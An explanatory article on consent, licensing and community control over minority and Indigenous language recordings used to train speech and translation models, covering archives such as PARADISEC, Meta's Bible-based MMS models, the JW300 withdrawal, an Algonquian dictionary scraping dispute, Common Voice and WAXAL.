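# Consent and community control when collecting minority language data for AI models

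## Language documentation, language archives and AI models

Language documentation is the branch of linguistics that makes lasting records of how people speak, most often in languages with few speakers or little writing. Linguists place these records in language archives, which preserve them and set terms for their use. AI developers now want the same material, because a program that transcribes, translates or speaks a language has to learn it from examples. Linguists and speakers have argued for decades over who must agree before anyone records a language, who controls the recordings afterwards and what the speakers should receive in return. The archives' rules grew out of that argument, and people who know both language documentation and AI now disagree about whether those rules suit recordings used to train AI models.

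### Four kinds of language

Writers on the subject call these languages minority, endangered, Indigenous or low-resource, sometimes interchangeably. A minority language is the language of a smaller or less powerful group within a state. Hungarian in Romania is a minority language, but it is not endangered, Indigenous or low-resource, because parents pass it on to their children, it is the national language of neighbouring Hungary, and developers can find plenty of text in it.

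A low-resource language has little digital text or transcribed speech for training models, however many people speak it. Bislama, a creole with a mostly English vocabulary, is the national language of Vanuatu. *Easper* (2026), a speech-recognition project for field linguists, reports about 300,000 speakers. Bislama developed in the second half of the nineteenth century, and *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026) distinguishes it from Vanuatu's Indigenous languages. People across the country use it every day, so it is hardly a minority or endangered language there. Yet *The University of Melbourne WMT 2026 CreoleMT Submission* (2026), an entry in a machine-translation contest, found no consumer translation product that covers it.

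The remaining two labels, endangered and Indigenous, overlap more with the others. An endangered language is one that adults are ceasing to pass on to children. Manx, the Celtic language of the Isle of Man, is endangered, though governments do not usually count the Manx among Indigenous peoples. Like nearly every endangered language, it has few speakers and few texts. An Indigenous language is the language of an Indigenous people, a term that Czaykowska-Higgins (2009), in *Research Models, Community Engagement, and Linguistic Fieldwork*, applies to the First Nations, Inuit and Métis of Canada and to Indigenous communities elsewhere. An Indigenous language does not have to be endangered or a minority language. Most Paraguayans speak Guaraní, for instance, but it is still low-resource, and Indigenous languages with plentiful data are hard to find. *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription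 for Predominately Oral Languages* (Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal, 2025) cites a 2020 estimate by Joshi and colleagues that only 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages are well resourced.

Although the four labels overlap, an engineer usually picks a language because it is low-resource, while the claims its speakers can make on the engineer tend to rest on one of the other three.

### What a documentation contains

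In 1998 the German linguist Nikolaus Himmelmann argued that language documentation should be a separate field from description, the writing of grammars and dictionaries. It would produce a "record of the linguistic practices and traditions of a speech community", a phrase that McDonnell, Berez-Kroeker and Holton quote in *Reflections on Language Documentation 20 Years after Himmelmann 1998* (2018). Himmelmann pointed out in *Language documentation* (2006) that nobody can work out from a grammar and a dictionary how speakers greet each other in the morning or negotiate a marriage. So documenters record speech of many kinds, including gossip, baby talk, ritual and quarrels between village elders.

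Language documenters work in sessions, such as one folktale or one conversation. For each session, the documenter makes an audio or video recording, transcribes what the speakers said, translates it into a more widely spoken language, and adds metadata, the information about the recording. Himmelmann's list of metadata includes when and where the session took place, who spoke and who else was present, who made the recording and with what equipment, what the talk was about, and who may have access to it. *Language documentation in the 21st century* (Austin 2014) describes a sequence in which documenters record, transfer the files to a data management system, add the transcript and translation, archive the result with access and usage rights attached, and publish something from it for the people who might use it.

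This design makes two commitments that can conflict when a developer asks for a collection. Himmelmann meant the record to serve "generations and user groups whose identity is still unknown", with questions that nobody had yet raised. Training a speech model is a clear example of an unforeseen use, and a developer could fairly say that the definition invited it. But the same format also includes a field in every session's metadata for who may open the files. Himmelmann's 1998 paper also assumed that the interests and rights of the speakers and their community come before those of science, a point that Czaykowska-Higgins draws out in *Reflections on ethics*.

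Large grants helped build institutions for language documentation. Austin counts 80 projects funded by the Volkswagen Foundation between 2001 and 2013, for more than 60 million euros, and about 300 funded by the Endangered Languages Documentation Programme in London, which began with £15 million. These funders expected grantees to archive what they recorded. Other archives set out to rescue older material. Three Australian universities run PARADISEC, the Pacific and Regional Archive for Digital Sources in Endangered Cultures, which concentrates on field tapes from the 1950s and 1960s. It holds 18,500 hours of audio and 4,000 hours of video from 1,400 languages. Its staff say their main motive is to return recordings to the people recorded and their descendants.

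An archive involves people in four roles. The speaker is the person on the recording. The depositor, often the linguist who made the recordings, places the collection in the archive and settles its terms there. A collection steward looks after the collection over the years and answers requests about it, a job that may stay with the depositor or pass to an heir, a colleague or a community body. The user is whoever opens the files. One person can fill several roles, as when someone records a grandmother and deposits the recording. Usually, though, the speaker never deals with the archive. Gawne and Berez-Kroeker observe in *Reflections on Reproducible Research* that many speakers lack the internet access they would need to listen to what it holds. An AI developer is a user, but the users Himmelmann had in mind were the speech community, education and language-planning agencies, and researchers.

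### From research on speakers to research with them

For most of the twentieth century, linguists decided what to ask and speakers answered. William Samarin's 1967 fieldwork textbook called the speaker an "informant". Czaykowska-Higgins collects the complaints that followed. Elders in British Columbia who had felt like sources of data for linguists' publications became hesitant to work even with language programmes. Mayan critics in Guatemala told linguists that their work was still political despite their goodwill, sound methods and literacy teaching, which shocked some of the linguists. Communities found that the record of their own heritage depended on an outsider's spare time and grant money. The anthropologist Jane Hill told of a linguist who was chatting in an Indigenous language at a dance when a drunken local man pulled a knife and accused white people of having taken everything else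 and now "stealing our language". Peter Ladefoged, however, argued in 1992 that linguists should present the facts with professional detachment and not presume to weigh the loss of a language against a country's other burdens. Nancy Dorian replied the next year that even recording a threatened language for posterity is a political act.

Deborah Cameron and colleagues had by then distinguished three kinds of research. Research *on* speakers protects them from harm but gives them no say over its aims. In research *on and for* them, the researcher also uses expertise to support their cause, for example by studying place names that support a land claim. Research *on, for and with* them lets speakers help to set the priorities. Czaykowska-Higgins added research *by* speakers. In what she calls Community-Based Language Research, members of the community direct the work as partners and may train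 until they no longer need an outside linguist. She presented this as one end of a continuum and thought that a linguist-led project does less harm where a language has millions of speakers or political strength behind it. Critics of the collaborative model add that it comes largely from settler countries such as Canada and Australia and does not fit everywhere. Even so, by 2018 McDonnell and colleagues could describe the "lone wolf" linguist, who arrives, gathers data and goes back to the university, as no longer acceptable.

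### How a model learns a language

A developer who works from files may never meet the speakers, and so is further removed from them than Samarin's linguist was. Developers can use the files to train systems for speech recognition, which turns speech into text, or speech synthesis, which turns text into speech. Current systems for both are neural networks, which are long calculations controlled by millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, the network predicts an output, such as the words in a clip, and a program compares the prediction with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to make the next prediction more accurate.

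Training usually happens in two stages. The first, pretraining, is long and expensive. The model learns patterns that languages share from a huge mixture of speech or text, often in many languages. The result is a foundation model, which other people can adapt through fine-tuning, the second stage, by training it further on a small set of examples from one language or task. Whisper, a speech-recognition model that OpenAI released for anyone to use, is a common starting point. Fine-tuning produces a new set of weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model without the recordings used to train it.

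Fine-tuning a speech model takes little computing. *Breaking the Transcription Bottleneck* (2025) adapted two pretrained models to linguists' field recordings, and each run took between about one minute and one hour on a single graphics processor. The recordings included personal histories, folk tales and, in one language, traditional singing. Fine-tuning also requires recordings paired with transcripts, and transcripts are scarce. Linguists had long called this shortage the "transcription bottleneck", because they can record far more than they can transcribe.

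Transcription is slow in any language and much slower in languages that people rarely write. Diarra and colleagues timed ten people as they corrected machine-made transcripts of Bambara, a widely spoken language of Mali. The team finished 53.6 hours of speech in 25 working days, which is about 36 hours of labour for each hour of audio. That figure assumes that everyone worked a full eight-hour day at home, despite power cuts and bad connections. When three of the transcribers worked under observation in an office, they needed about 30 hours for each hour of audio. The usual estimate for English is three to six hours, but it comes from commercial transcription firms, and one review found that English can take fourteen. All the Bambara transcribers who answered a survey had university degrees, but two-thirds had studied written Bambara for less than three years. Bambara does have a fairly stable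 spelling. For a language with no writing system, a trained linguist may need half an hour to two hours to transcribe one minute of audio.

Each extra hour of speech also improves a model more in a minority language than in English, where recognisers have already learned from so much speech that one more hour makes no visible difference. *Fine-Tuning Whisper for Automatic Speech Recognition in Baniwa* (2026) describes a recogniser for Baniwa, an Indigenous language of the north-west Amazon, that reached a word error rate of 37.5% after training on 32 minutes of speech. The word error rate counts wrong, missing and extra words against a correct transcript, so lower is better. The result somewhat overstates how well the system works, since the clips averaged about 1.4 seconds and held single words or short phrases. With further training the error rose to 40%, a sign that the model had begun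 to memorise its few examples.

Later gains require far more speech. *WARDEN* (2026) reports that researchers working on Swiss German needed over 900 hours to bring errors down from 45% to 18%, while its own system for an endangered language had only six hours. These figures come from different languages and tests, so they do not form a single curve. In experiments on Manx, *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary* (2025) found that variety of speakers and styles mattered more than quantity, and that a system trained on one voice got worse with more recordings of it.

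Some languages have only about an hour of transcribed speech. *QuaSR* (2026) took four Vanuatu collections from PARADISEC, and the one for Nguna, a language with about 9,500 speakers, contains 1.02 hours. A handful of refusals could keep a Nguna speech recogniser from working, which no single person's refusal could do to an English one.

### PARADISEC's recogniser

Archivists also want automatic transcription, because old collections often reach PARADISEC with only a few notes on the tape box. Even a rough transcript would let people search the recordings for a name, a place or a story, which would help families looking for a grandparent's voice as well as linguists.

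PARADISEC's *Large language models for small languages* describes a first attempt. Over three years, the archive's researchers worked with an Australian government agency and local teams to record 90 hours of speech in three Pacific creoles (Bislama, Solomon Islands Pijin and Tok Pisin) and transcribe 60 of them. The speakers talked about earthquakes, cyclones and tsunamis because the agency wanted tools for Australians on relief missions. The archive gave 38 hours of transcribed audio to Aso Mahmudi, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Melbourne, who built a speech recogniser that divided up and transcribed another 22 hours. Together these make up the 60 hours transcribed across all three creoles, so the training audio was probably not only in Bislama. The recogniser's output was of high quality, but a person still had to check it.

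The team went furthest with Bislama. Another doctoral student, Raphaël Merx, used the Bislama transcripts and their English translations, about 6,500 sentences, to make a translation tool. The archive's staff showed it to Vanuatu's language services department, because the constitution requires the government to translate its legislation and paperwork into French, English and Bislama. The department supported a bid for funding to develop it. The tool was first intended for foreign relief workers, but it may end up serving the people whose speech was used to make it, at least within the narrow subject of disaster recovery. PARADISEC plans to make the creole recordings and transcripts openly available.

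The creole project recorded people with such tools in mind from the start, but the next steps rely on material with a different history. A team at Melbourne is training a recogniser on transcripts of Nafsan, an Indigenous language of central Vanuatu that people still speak every day, and plans to extend it to the neighbouring languages Lelepa and Nguna. *Easper* also trained on Nafsan and Nguna, and describes both sets as archival field recordings, open to users with permission. After Lelepa and Nguna, the archive hopes to use the recogniser on the many recordings in related languages that arrived with almost no metadata. A recogniser would be most useful for those recordings, but an archivist may be unable to look up who is speaking on them or on what terms that person agreed to speak.

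## How minority language data reach AI models

Archives are one source of minority language data for developers, but seldom the first. Developers also copy speech and text from the open web, reuse religious recordings, extract the contents of online dictionaries, ask volunteers to record themselves and recruit speakers for new recordings. Volunteers and recruits know that developers want their speech for software. People who gave a radio interview, recorded a chapter of the Bible or supplied an example sentence for a dictionary agreed to do that, but probably heard nothing about AI.

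Whoever publishes such a collection usually attaches a licence, often a standard one from Creative Commons, a non-profit organisation. Its basic licence, CC BY, lets anyone reuse a work if they credit the maker. Adding NC excludes commercial use, SA requires people who adapt the work to share the result on the same terms, and ND forbids them to share adaptations. CC0 gives up the owner's rights as far as the law allows. Speakers rarely choose the licence. Ernst van Gassen's *Open but Incompatible* (2026) audited more than twenty families of collections in African languages and concluded that developers rarely apply the rules on licence compatibility. For example, nobody may combine BY-SA and BY-NC material in one published dataset, and an ND clause rules out even annotating a text. Tanzil, a source of Quran text, is labelled CC BY but has an ND clause.

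### The open web

A web crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and saves what it finds. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori (about 0.2%), according to *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*, a 2023 article on Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site. People who post a broadcast or a video do not learn that a crawler has copied it, so they have no chance to refuse.

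OpenAI's launch of Whisper in September 2022 alarmed many Māori. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist, compared data to land and natural resources and told Context that Indigenous peoples without sovereignty over their data "will simply be re-colonised". Peter-Lucas Jones runs Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori broadcaster that has built its own Māori speech recogniser. Jones thought AI could "absolutely assist" in reviving Indigenous languages, but was worried that an outside organisation had released a Māori model and that developers scraped the web with little regard for bias or intellectual property. Jones believed the communities that the data came from should decide whether anyone uses it, and for what. OpenAI did not respond to the reporter's request for comment.

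The New Zealand government wants a million people to speak basic Māori by 2040, so demand for Māori software will grow regardless of what happens to Whisper. Jones and OpenAI could both supply that software, and the dispute is over who gets to do so. Michael Running Wolf, who founded the non-profit Indigenous in AI, raised a more practical difficulty in the same article. A federally recognised tribe in the United States can restrict data collection on its reservation but not outside it, and a crawler can collect data online without entering the reservation.

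Asking for permission after the data have been collected is often impossible. Van Gassen checked the Congolese Radio Corpus, which depends on web addresses for its sources, and found that 402 of the 405 addresses no longer worked. A researcher would have only three working links for tracing the broadcasters, and the people they interviewed would be even harder to find.

Crawlers also collect bad text. Late in 2023, a social service in Quebec's prison system asked a linguist for help with a notice in Cree, because some prisoners could not read the syllabic script. The staff had mistaken an online tool that converts Cree from one script to another for a translator, so the notice was French in Cree characters. If the service had posted it online, a crawler could have saved it as Cree. Books written by AI add to the problem. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public corporation that supports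 First Nations languages in British Columbia, describes some of these in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization* (2026), written with the Endangered Languages Project and Aidan Pine. Sellers on Amazon have offered vocabulary books for Indigenous languages that were full of false information and credited to authors who do not exist. In a language with few texts, a small amount of such material can make up a noticeable share of what a crawler finds.

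The web has too little speech in most minority languages. Whisper transcribes 99 languages but does badly on many of the smaller ones. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (2026) tested it, without further training, on 19 African languages in *WAXAL*, a speech collection that Google Research built with African partners. Its average word error rate was 122%, which is possible because extra words count as errors. Whisper transcribed about half of the Amharic clips in the wrong script, even though Amharic has tens of millions of speakers and an official role in Ethiopia. Developers who want to cover a thousand languages have to look elsewhere, and for several years they have mostly used the Bible.

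### Bible readings and Massively Multilingual Speech

Christian organisations have recorded people reading the New Testament in well over a thousand languages and put the recordings online, often beside the written text. These readings are close to ideal for training a speech recogniser because the transcript already exists. Meta's Massively Multilingual Speech (MMS) project used them on a larger scale than anyone had attempted before. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (Pratap, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) describes taking audio and text from the websites Faith Comes By Hearing, goto.bible and bible.com. The project collected 1,626 recordings in 1,362 languages, totalling about 55,000 hours.

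The recordings were whole chapters, some of them 43 minutes long. Speech models need short clips, so the team had to match each verse to its stretch of sound, in languages that none of its existing models had learned. It first converted every script into plain Latin letters. It then trained a model on 8,000 hours of other speech in 127 languages to match sounds with those letters, and used that model to cut the chapters into verses averaging about 12 seconds. It trained a better model on the verses that matched best and cut the chapters again. Finally, because readers sometimes paraphrased or added their own comments, the team trained a separate recogniser on half of each recording, tested it on the other half and threw out clips with too many errors. This left 44,700 hours of transcribed speech in 1,107 languages, or about 40 hours per language on average. By comparison, Nguna has one hour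 of transcribed archive recordings.

Almost none of the procedure required speakers of the languages, and the team could not find speakers for most of them. The team also took audio from Global Recordings Network, another Christian organisation, which offers Bible stories, songs and evangelistic messages without transcripts. It used these recordings, 7,700 hours in 3,809 languages, to train a model to identify which language a person is speaking.

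Meta released a pretrained model that covers 1,406 languages, a speech recogniser for 1,107, speech synthesisers for the same 1,107 and a language identifier for 4,017. The recogniser's CC BY-NC licence bans commercial use, and *WaxalNet* (2026), a project that adapted the recogniser to African languages, had to keep that ban in its own versions. Meta trained each synthesiser on one recording. Most of the recordings have a single speaker, usually a man, so in most of these languages the artificial voice is based on one person's voice, which neighbours in a small community may well recognise.

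Pratap and colleagues consulted Christian ethicists about using the text of the New Testament, and were told that most Christians would not consider it too sacred for machine learning. The team noted that this would not hold for some other religious texts, such as the Quran. After building the models, the team also looked for errors by asking native speakers about languages where the recogniser seemed to overuse religious vocabulary. A Mongolian speaker found that most of the suspect words were ordinary ones. In Persian, the recogniser had written the word for "hand" 15 times as often as a comparison model. The paper's discussion of ethics does not mention the readers or the communities whose languages they spoke.

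Pine and the Council accuse Meta of building synthesisers for four Indigenous languages of Canada with data scraped from Faith Comes By Hearing, in "apparent violation" of that organisation's terms, and of releasing the synthesisers without the speakers' knowledge or permission. They add that the open release compounds the harm because it lets anyone reuse the voices. They also write that Meta consulted no Indigenous communities or speakers before building and releasing the synthesisers, and the ethics discussion in Meta's paper mentions no such consultation. Their statement includes no reply from Meta.

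The charge that Meta breached the terms is plausible, but it depends on how Meta obtained the files. Faith Comes By Hearing's *License* (2021) covers developers who connect their apps to its Bible library. They must describe their purpose, request a key, offer the content free of charge and use it only in ways that fit the organisation's statement of faith. Listeners may use the content for personal, non-commercial purposes, and any other use needs further consent. Most of the content may not be downloaded from the platform. Training a speech model is plainly outside those permissions. But the agreement binds people who use that connection, and Meta's paper lists its three source websites together without explaining how the team downloaded from each. Whether a breach would also be unlawful is a separate question.

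Complying with the terms would not have answered the second accusation, because the terms protect the publisher and the organisations that license translations to it. A reader in Ghana or Alberta who recorded the Gospel of Mark for fellow believers is not a party to them. Even if Meta had asked Faith Comes By Hearing for permission and received it, that reader might not have found out.

In Meta's favour, the models work, and many of the 1,107 languages had no usable recogniser before. When Diack and colleagues tested the MMS recogniser on everyday African speech, which is very different from scripture, its average error rate was 51% on the 17 languages it covered, against Whisper's 122% on all 19. A company that had to find and consult a representative body for each language would have covered far fewer, and some speakers would have gone without a tool they wanted. This argument is stronger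 for the recognisers than for the synthesisers, because a recogniser does not reproduce anybody's voice.

Some publishers of scripture have since added rules about AI. API.Bible's *What If I Want to Train AI With a Copyright Bible?* requires developers to get written consent from both the platform and the translation's owner before using its content to train or improve a model. The rule applies to any amount of text and includes translations under Creative Commons licences. API.Bible was not among Meta's sources. Its rule, like Faith Comes By Hearing's, gives publishers a veto but gives speakers no more control than they had before.

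### The withdrawal of JW300

Publishers can enforce a veto over the use of their texts. The Jehovah's Witnesses translate their literature into hundreds of languages and publish it on their website, jw.org. Researchers extracted the texts and matched the translations sentence by sentence to make JW300, a collection in 300 languages with around 100,000 sentence pairs for many of them. OPUS, a public library of translated texts, distributed it. For many African languages, JW300 was one of the few large sources for training translation systems, and Masakhane, a network of researchers who build language technology for Africa, relied on it for its early systems.

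The case study *Masakhane* reports that in 2023 lawyers at the Centre for Intellectual Property and Information Technology in Nairobi audited the project's data and found that jw.org's copyright notice forbids text and data mining. Masakhane's organisers then asked for permission, and the Jehovah's Witnesses refused. The network gave up the collection, JW300, halted translation projects that depended on it and could not share the models it had trained. It moved towards gathering its own material, in projects such as Kencorpus. Van Gassen confirms that OPUS removed JW300 after a legal audit established that it breached the website's terms.

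Masakhane and Meta had both used religious material whose publishers set conditions. Masakhane, the smaller party and the one with African members, asked the publisher for permission, accepted its refusal and lost its models. Researchers at Google and elsewhere were still building on Meta's MMS in 2026. Masakhane's willingness to ask explains part of the difference. The law may also have contributed, because European and American rules give researchers more room to mine texts than most African countries' rules do.

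The withdrawal protected a copyright owner, and the takedown procedure in libraries of this kind is meant for owners. OPUS promises to take down files if anyone questions their legality, but its formal notice is for people who find material that they own. A community of speakers would have trouble using that form for a translation owned by a religious publisher, even if members of the community had produced it.

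### Dictionaries and archives

Dictionaries hold less text than a Bible, but the text is often much better because speakers and linguists have checked every entry. The Algonquian Dictionaries and Language Resources project has spent more than twenty years building dictionaries, verb guides and story collections with speakers of related languages spoken from the Atlantic to the Rocky Mountains, including Cree, Innu and Atikamekw. Users search for more than a million words a year in its 12 dictionaries. Its linguistic atlas holds 25,108 sound files from 68 speakers. Anyone can look up a word, but the underlying databases are on secure servers where each language group has its own access.

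Three groups of outsiders were interested in this material in 2023, and the project has published accounts of all three without naming them. Linguists at a European university were using AI to study how word forms change, and wanted to add Algonquian languages to their mostly Indo-European data. They asked for the verb guides and a dictionary of the reconstructed ancestor of those languages. They also asked whether they could scrape the site if no spreadsheet existed, and whether they could later archive the data in an open format. After several messages and a video call, they drafted a restrictive agreement that respected OCAP, the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession, and revised it with the project. The Indigenous group still declined because of something another team had done. The linguists accepted the decision and left Algonquian languages out of their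 research.

That other team consisted of computer scientists who wanted to build machine translation for one Algonquian language. Its leader had approached Indigenous organisations and scholars, who replied that they were not interested in AI and machine translation at the moment. In March 2023 two students from the team asked the dictionary's editors for the full database, and the editors told them they needed the language group's permission. The team went ahead without it, extracted every trilingual example sentence in the dictionary, and ran its experiments on them. The public site did not offer these sentences as a complete set. In October 2023 the team presented a paper at a conference and claimed to have collaborated with the Indigenous group. One of the dictionary's co-editors, an Indigenous scholar, was at the conference and noticed.

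The Indigenous organisations and the dictionary's four editors sent a joint letter demanding that the team delete the data from every repository, corpus and backup as soon as possible, stop using the word "collaboration" and remember the OCAP principles. The letter covered copies of the sentences, but a translation model already trained on them is harder to deal with because its weights contain no file to delete.

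In the third case, a web design company offered an Indigenous institution a better-looking version of an oral stories site that the project had helped build between 2010 and 2013. The person who signed the contract judged the site by its appearance and did not know about the database underneath. The company scraped the audio, text and video from the public pages, rebuilt the database with many mistakes, and put everything on a commercial server whose terms nobody at the project knows. The institution paid a large sum, and a tenth of it would probably have covered a proper update. As far as the project knows, the company was selling a website and not training a model. But it charged the community for its own recordings, and an AI company could do the same with a chatbot or a synthetic voice.

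After these events, the project's staff posted a notice above the credits of every dictionary and verb guide: "Data-mining and scraping strictly prohibited." They removed the words "without permission" from an earlier draft because they had no time to handle requests and consult every group concerned. They asked their system administrator to track automated visitors, and halted some of their work on improving search and on letting other software query the dictionaries. One team's unauthorised scraping therefore made the dictionaries less useful to everyone else, including the European linguists who had asked for permission. Neither research team had offered any payment. Pine and the Council now advise communities to take similar steps by publishing terms of use, blocking scrapers and considering whether some of their language data should be public at all.

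A notice does not block a scraper. An archive has more control over files it keeps closed to the public, such as PARADISEC's Nafsan and Nguna recordings, because a developer has to ask for access. The speakers on such recordings may not have known that their speech could be used to train AI models. Most of them talked to a linguist for a grammar, a dictionary or a record for their grandchildren, often decades before speech recognition worked in any language.

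### Volunteers

Common Voice, which the non-profit Mozilla runs, avoids the problem of old agreements because its contributors know from the start that they are giving their voices to train speech technology. Anyone can read short sentences aloud and check other people's clips on its website. Diack and colleagues report that it has more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages, over 80 of them African, with the hours spread very unevenly. Contributors are unpaid, and Mozilla releases the data under CC0.

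Common Voice releases its recordings under CC0, so contributors agree to every use at once, including ones they cannot foresee. Meta used the recordings both to pretrain its MMS models and to train the initial model that matched Bible readings to their texts. Volunteers who read Welsh or Luganda sentences thus helped to extract training data from religious recordings in a thousand other languages. Neither they nor the speakers of those languages had any say in this. Some volunteers would welcome such uses, but those who objected would have no grounds for complaint, so CC0 is a poor fit for a community that wants to decide case by case.

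Volunteer speech can be better training material for speech recognisers than the same amount of Bible readings. Pratap and colleagues trained recognisers for 18 languages on ten hours per language of either volunteer recordings from Common Voice or Bible readings, and tested both versions on recordings of people reading general text. On average, the Common Voice versions got 9.3% of characters wrong and the Bible versions 12.2%. Common Voice has many readers and subjects, while a New Testament recording tends to have one reader and one subject. A language community that can persuade a few dozen people to read for an evening or two may not need the Bible recordings. Finding those people is difficult in languages with few speakers, or few speakers who are used to reading them.

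The sentences that volunteers read also come with licences. *The ÌròyìnSpeech Text Corpus* (2026) contains 24,905 sentences in Yorùbá, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours. According to the project's records, some 11,000 of them came from two earlier collections that forbid commercial use. Editors had since split sentences, shortened them and replaced names with local ones. When the project compared its corpus with the originals, it found only 65 exact matches and another 921 sentences with substantial overlap. Although the project had been trying to keep track of sources, ordinary editing had erased the origin of about 10,000 sentences. The project could no longer tell which sentences carried the restriction, so it applied CC BY-NC, which forbids commercial use, to the whole corpus. This does not fully restrict commercial use, because some of the sentences are also in Common Voice under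 CC0, which lets anyone use them for any purpose.

### Recruited speakers

The most expensive way to collect minority language data is to find speakers, explain the purpose and record them. WAXAL is among the largest collections of such recordings in African languages. Five African organisations made the recordings between January 2021 and March 2024, with technical support from Google. Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda made recordings for speech recognition. The two universities, Media Trust and Loud and Clear worked on recordings for speech synthesis.

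For the recognition data, the partners showed people pictures on at least 50 locally relevant topics and asked them to describe the pictures in their own language. This gives more natural speech than reading aloud and lets people who do not read the language take part. The transcribed recordings come from 5,021 speakers and total about 2,340 hours in 19 languages. Another 11,760 hours have no transcripts. For the synthesis data, 103 voice actors recorded about 247 hours of scripted speech in studios. The whole collection covers 27 languages. Digital Umuganda used a similar method for Afrivoice, a smaller published set with about 600 transcribed hours in six languages.

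Diack and colleagues report that everyone who took part in WAXAL gave informed consent to a release for research under a permissive licence, and that staff removed personal details from the recordings. They acknowledge that an accent can still reveal a speaker's background. The voice actors' recordings could readily be used to clone their voices. Diack and colleagues write that the actors' rights are "balanced against broad community benefit" and that they believe the benefits of the technology outweigh unforeseen risks. The developers made this judgement themselves, but the actors bear the risk. The local experts who transcribed the speech earned well above the local hourly average. The paper's ethics statement gives no such figure for the speakers, so it is unclear what, if anything, they received for describing pictures.

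Diack and colleagues call the arrangement a "community-owned partnership model", and the African partners kept full ownership of what they collected. That ownership gives them less control than it appears to, because they had also committed to open access. The collection carries a CC BY licence, which lets anyone, including Google, use the recordings commercially if they give credit. An owner cannot take back a CC BY licence from people who already have the data. Pine and the Council ask for stricter terms, with communities owning both the data and the models and no open release without clear consent from a community language authority. The WAXAL partners, which are universities, companies and a media group, employ people who speak the languages. They may well have better links with speakers than Google does, but none of them is an authority that represents the Acholi or the Ewe.

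WAXAL's licence is in dispute. Diack and colleagues and *WaxalNet* both give it as CC BY 4.0, but van Gassen found that WAXAL's own page on Hugging Face, the website that hosts the files, contradicts this. Van Gassen classes it as a composite licence that its publishers misdescribe. If van Gassen is right, some of the speakers agreed to terms that differ from the stated licence. *WaxalNet* also attaches guidelines to its models that prohibit surveillance and non-consensual voice cloning. CC BY contains no such prohibitions, so the guidelines depend on users' goodwill or on other laws. Native speakers volunteered without pay to judge the project's transcripts and agreed to the use of their judgements. The project offered co-authorship to those who contributed enough.

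Further training on the new WAXAL recordings cut Whisper's average error rate on the 19 languages from 122% to 51%, and the MMS model's to 42%. MMS previously had no recogniser for two of the languages, Dagbani and Ikposo. After training on about 100 hours of speech in each, it got roughly half of the words wrong in Dagbani, which is good enough for a rough search of recordings, and three-quarters wrong in Ikposo, which is too many for most uses.

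WAXAL's partners recruited at least 165 people for each language in the speech recognition data, and more than 400 for some. Recruitment on this scale suits WAXAL's languages, which have more than 100 million speakers in total. For Nguna, 165 people would be about one in every 58 speakers.

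## Informed consent from the person recorded

Informed consent is agreement that a person gives after learning what they are agreeing to. FirstVoices' *What is informed consent?*, a guide for people who record Indigenous languages, divides it into three parts: the speaker receives the relevant information, understands it and agrees freely. When recordings are kept after the visit, two more parts become important. These are scope, or the uses the speaker agreed to, and duration, or how long the agreement lasts and whether the speaker can end it. Consent can fail in any of the five parts. For example, a speaker who hears a complete explanation in a language she only half follows has not understood it, and one who fears that the linguist will stop driving her mother to the clinic if she refuses has not agreed freely.

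Consent can also be specific, broad or continuing. Specific consent covers a use that the linguist names, such as a dictionary. Broad consent covers a kind of use, such as linguistic research, and leaves the details open. With continuing consent, the speaker and linguist renew their agreement as the project changes. The University of Edinburgh's *Informed consent in ethnographic research* describes the process as "dynamic and continuous".

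Language documentation has always needed some broad consent, because documenters make records for users they cannot yet name. Thieberger and Musgrave (2007), in *Documentary linguistics and ethical issues*, pointed out that collectors cannot tell speakers about uses that the collectors themselves cannot foresee, and left open how far this makes any negotiation of consent illegitimate. Consent can still be legitimate if everyone understands that a speaker who agrees to future research is trusting a particular linguist or archive, often after a long acquaintance, to judge uses she has never heard of. That arrangement does not include a developer who downloads the file thirty years later.

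### Licences and ethics boards

A dataset can have a valid copyright licence even if the people recorded never consented. Thieberger and Musgrave explain that under Australian law, the copyright in a recording belongs to whoever made it, though the performer may have some rights. A linguist can therefore license a tape without asking the person on it. Creative Commons licences also do not grant privacy or publicity rights, so a developer who follows the licence exactly may still lack the speaker's agreement.

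Approval from an ethics board is separate from the speaker's consent. The board, usually a university committee, reviews a research plan before the work starts. Robinson (2010), in *Informed consent among analog people in a digital world*, traces the American boards to rules for medical research that followed the Nuremberg trials of Nazi doctors. Universities set them up because the government made ethical review a condition of research funding. A company that collects speech with its own money may never go through such a review.

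*Ethics in language documentation and revitalization*, by Good, separates ethics from compliance with the rules of ethics review boards. Boards that follow the medical model tend to require anonymity and written forms, and may overlook harm to a whole community. Their forms often do more to limit the institution's legal liability than to inform participants. Good mentions a report that one community ostracised a researcher because of a board's inappropriate requirements. Good still considers the boards useful and advises linguists to explain their work to them, since American boards are usually flexible when given a reasonable argument.

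### How linguists ask in the field

A signature means little to someone who cannot read, and people who have had bad experiences with official papers may refuse to sign. The Declaration of Helsinki, the main international standard for medical research, accepts unwritten consent if it is documented and witnessed. Fieldworkers often record the conversation in which the speaker agrees. Robinson recommends talking through a checklist, because people follow a conversation more easily than a text read aloud. The checklist should cover the purpose of the research, what the speaker will do and for how long, the risks and benefits, any confidentiality, whom to contact, and the fact that taking part is voluntary.

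In 2010, John Hatton of SIL, a Christian language organisation, shared a draft consent script from Papua New Guinea on a linguists' mailing list. In it, the linguist tells speakers that their words and pictures will be put into a computer and given to a place like a university, which will keep them for a long time and let anyone see them. Hatton had found that some people, especially women, were puzzled that a linguist would ask their permission for anything, but that they gave a big smile and an answer when asked "is that ok, or not ok?"

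Hatton's script gave speakers a choice between letting everyone use a recording and not being recorded. Austin (2010), in *Informed consent in the jungle*, replied that speakers should be able to say who may use a recording and how. Someone might want only the family to hear a story, or might keep it secret for five years and then let the men of the clan see the pictures without the sound. Austin also advised linguists to discuss access over a period of time before producing the university's form.

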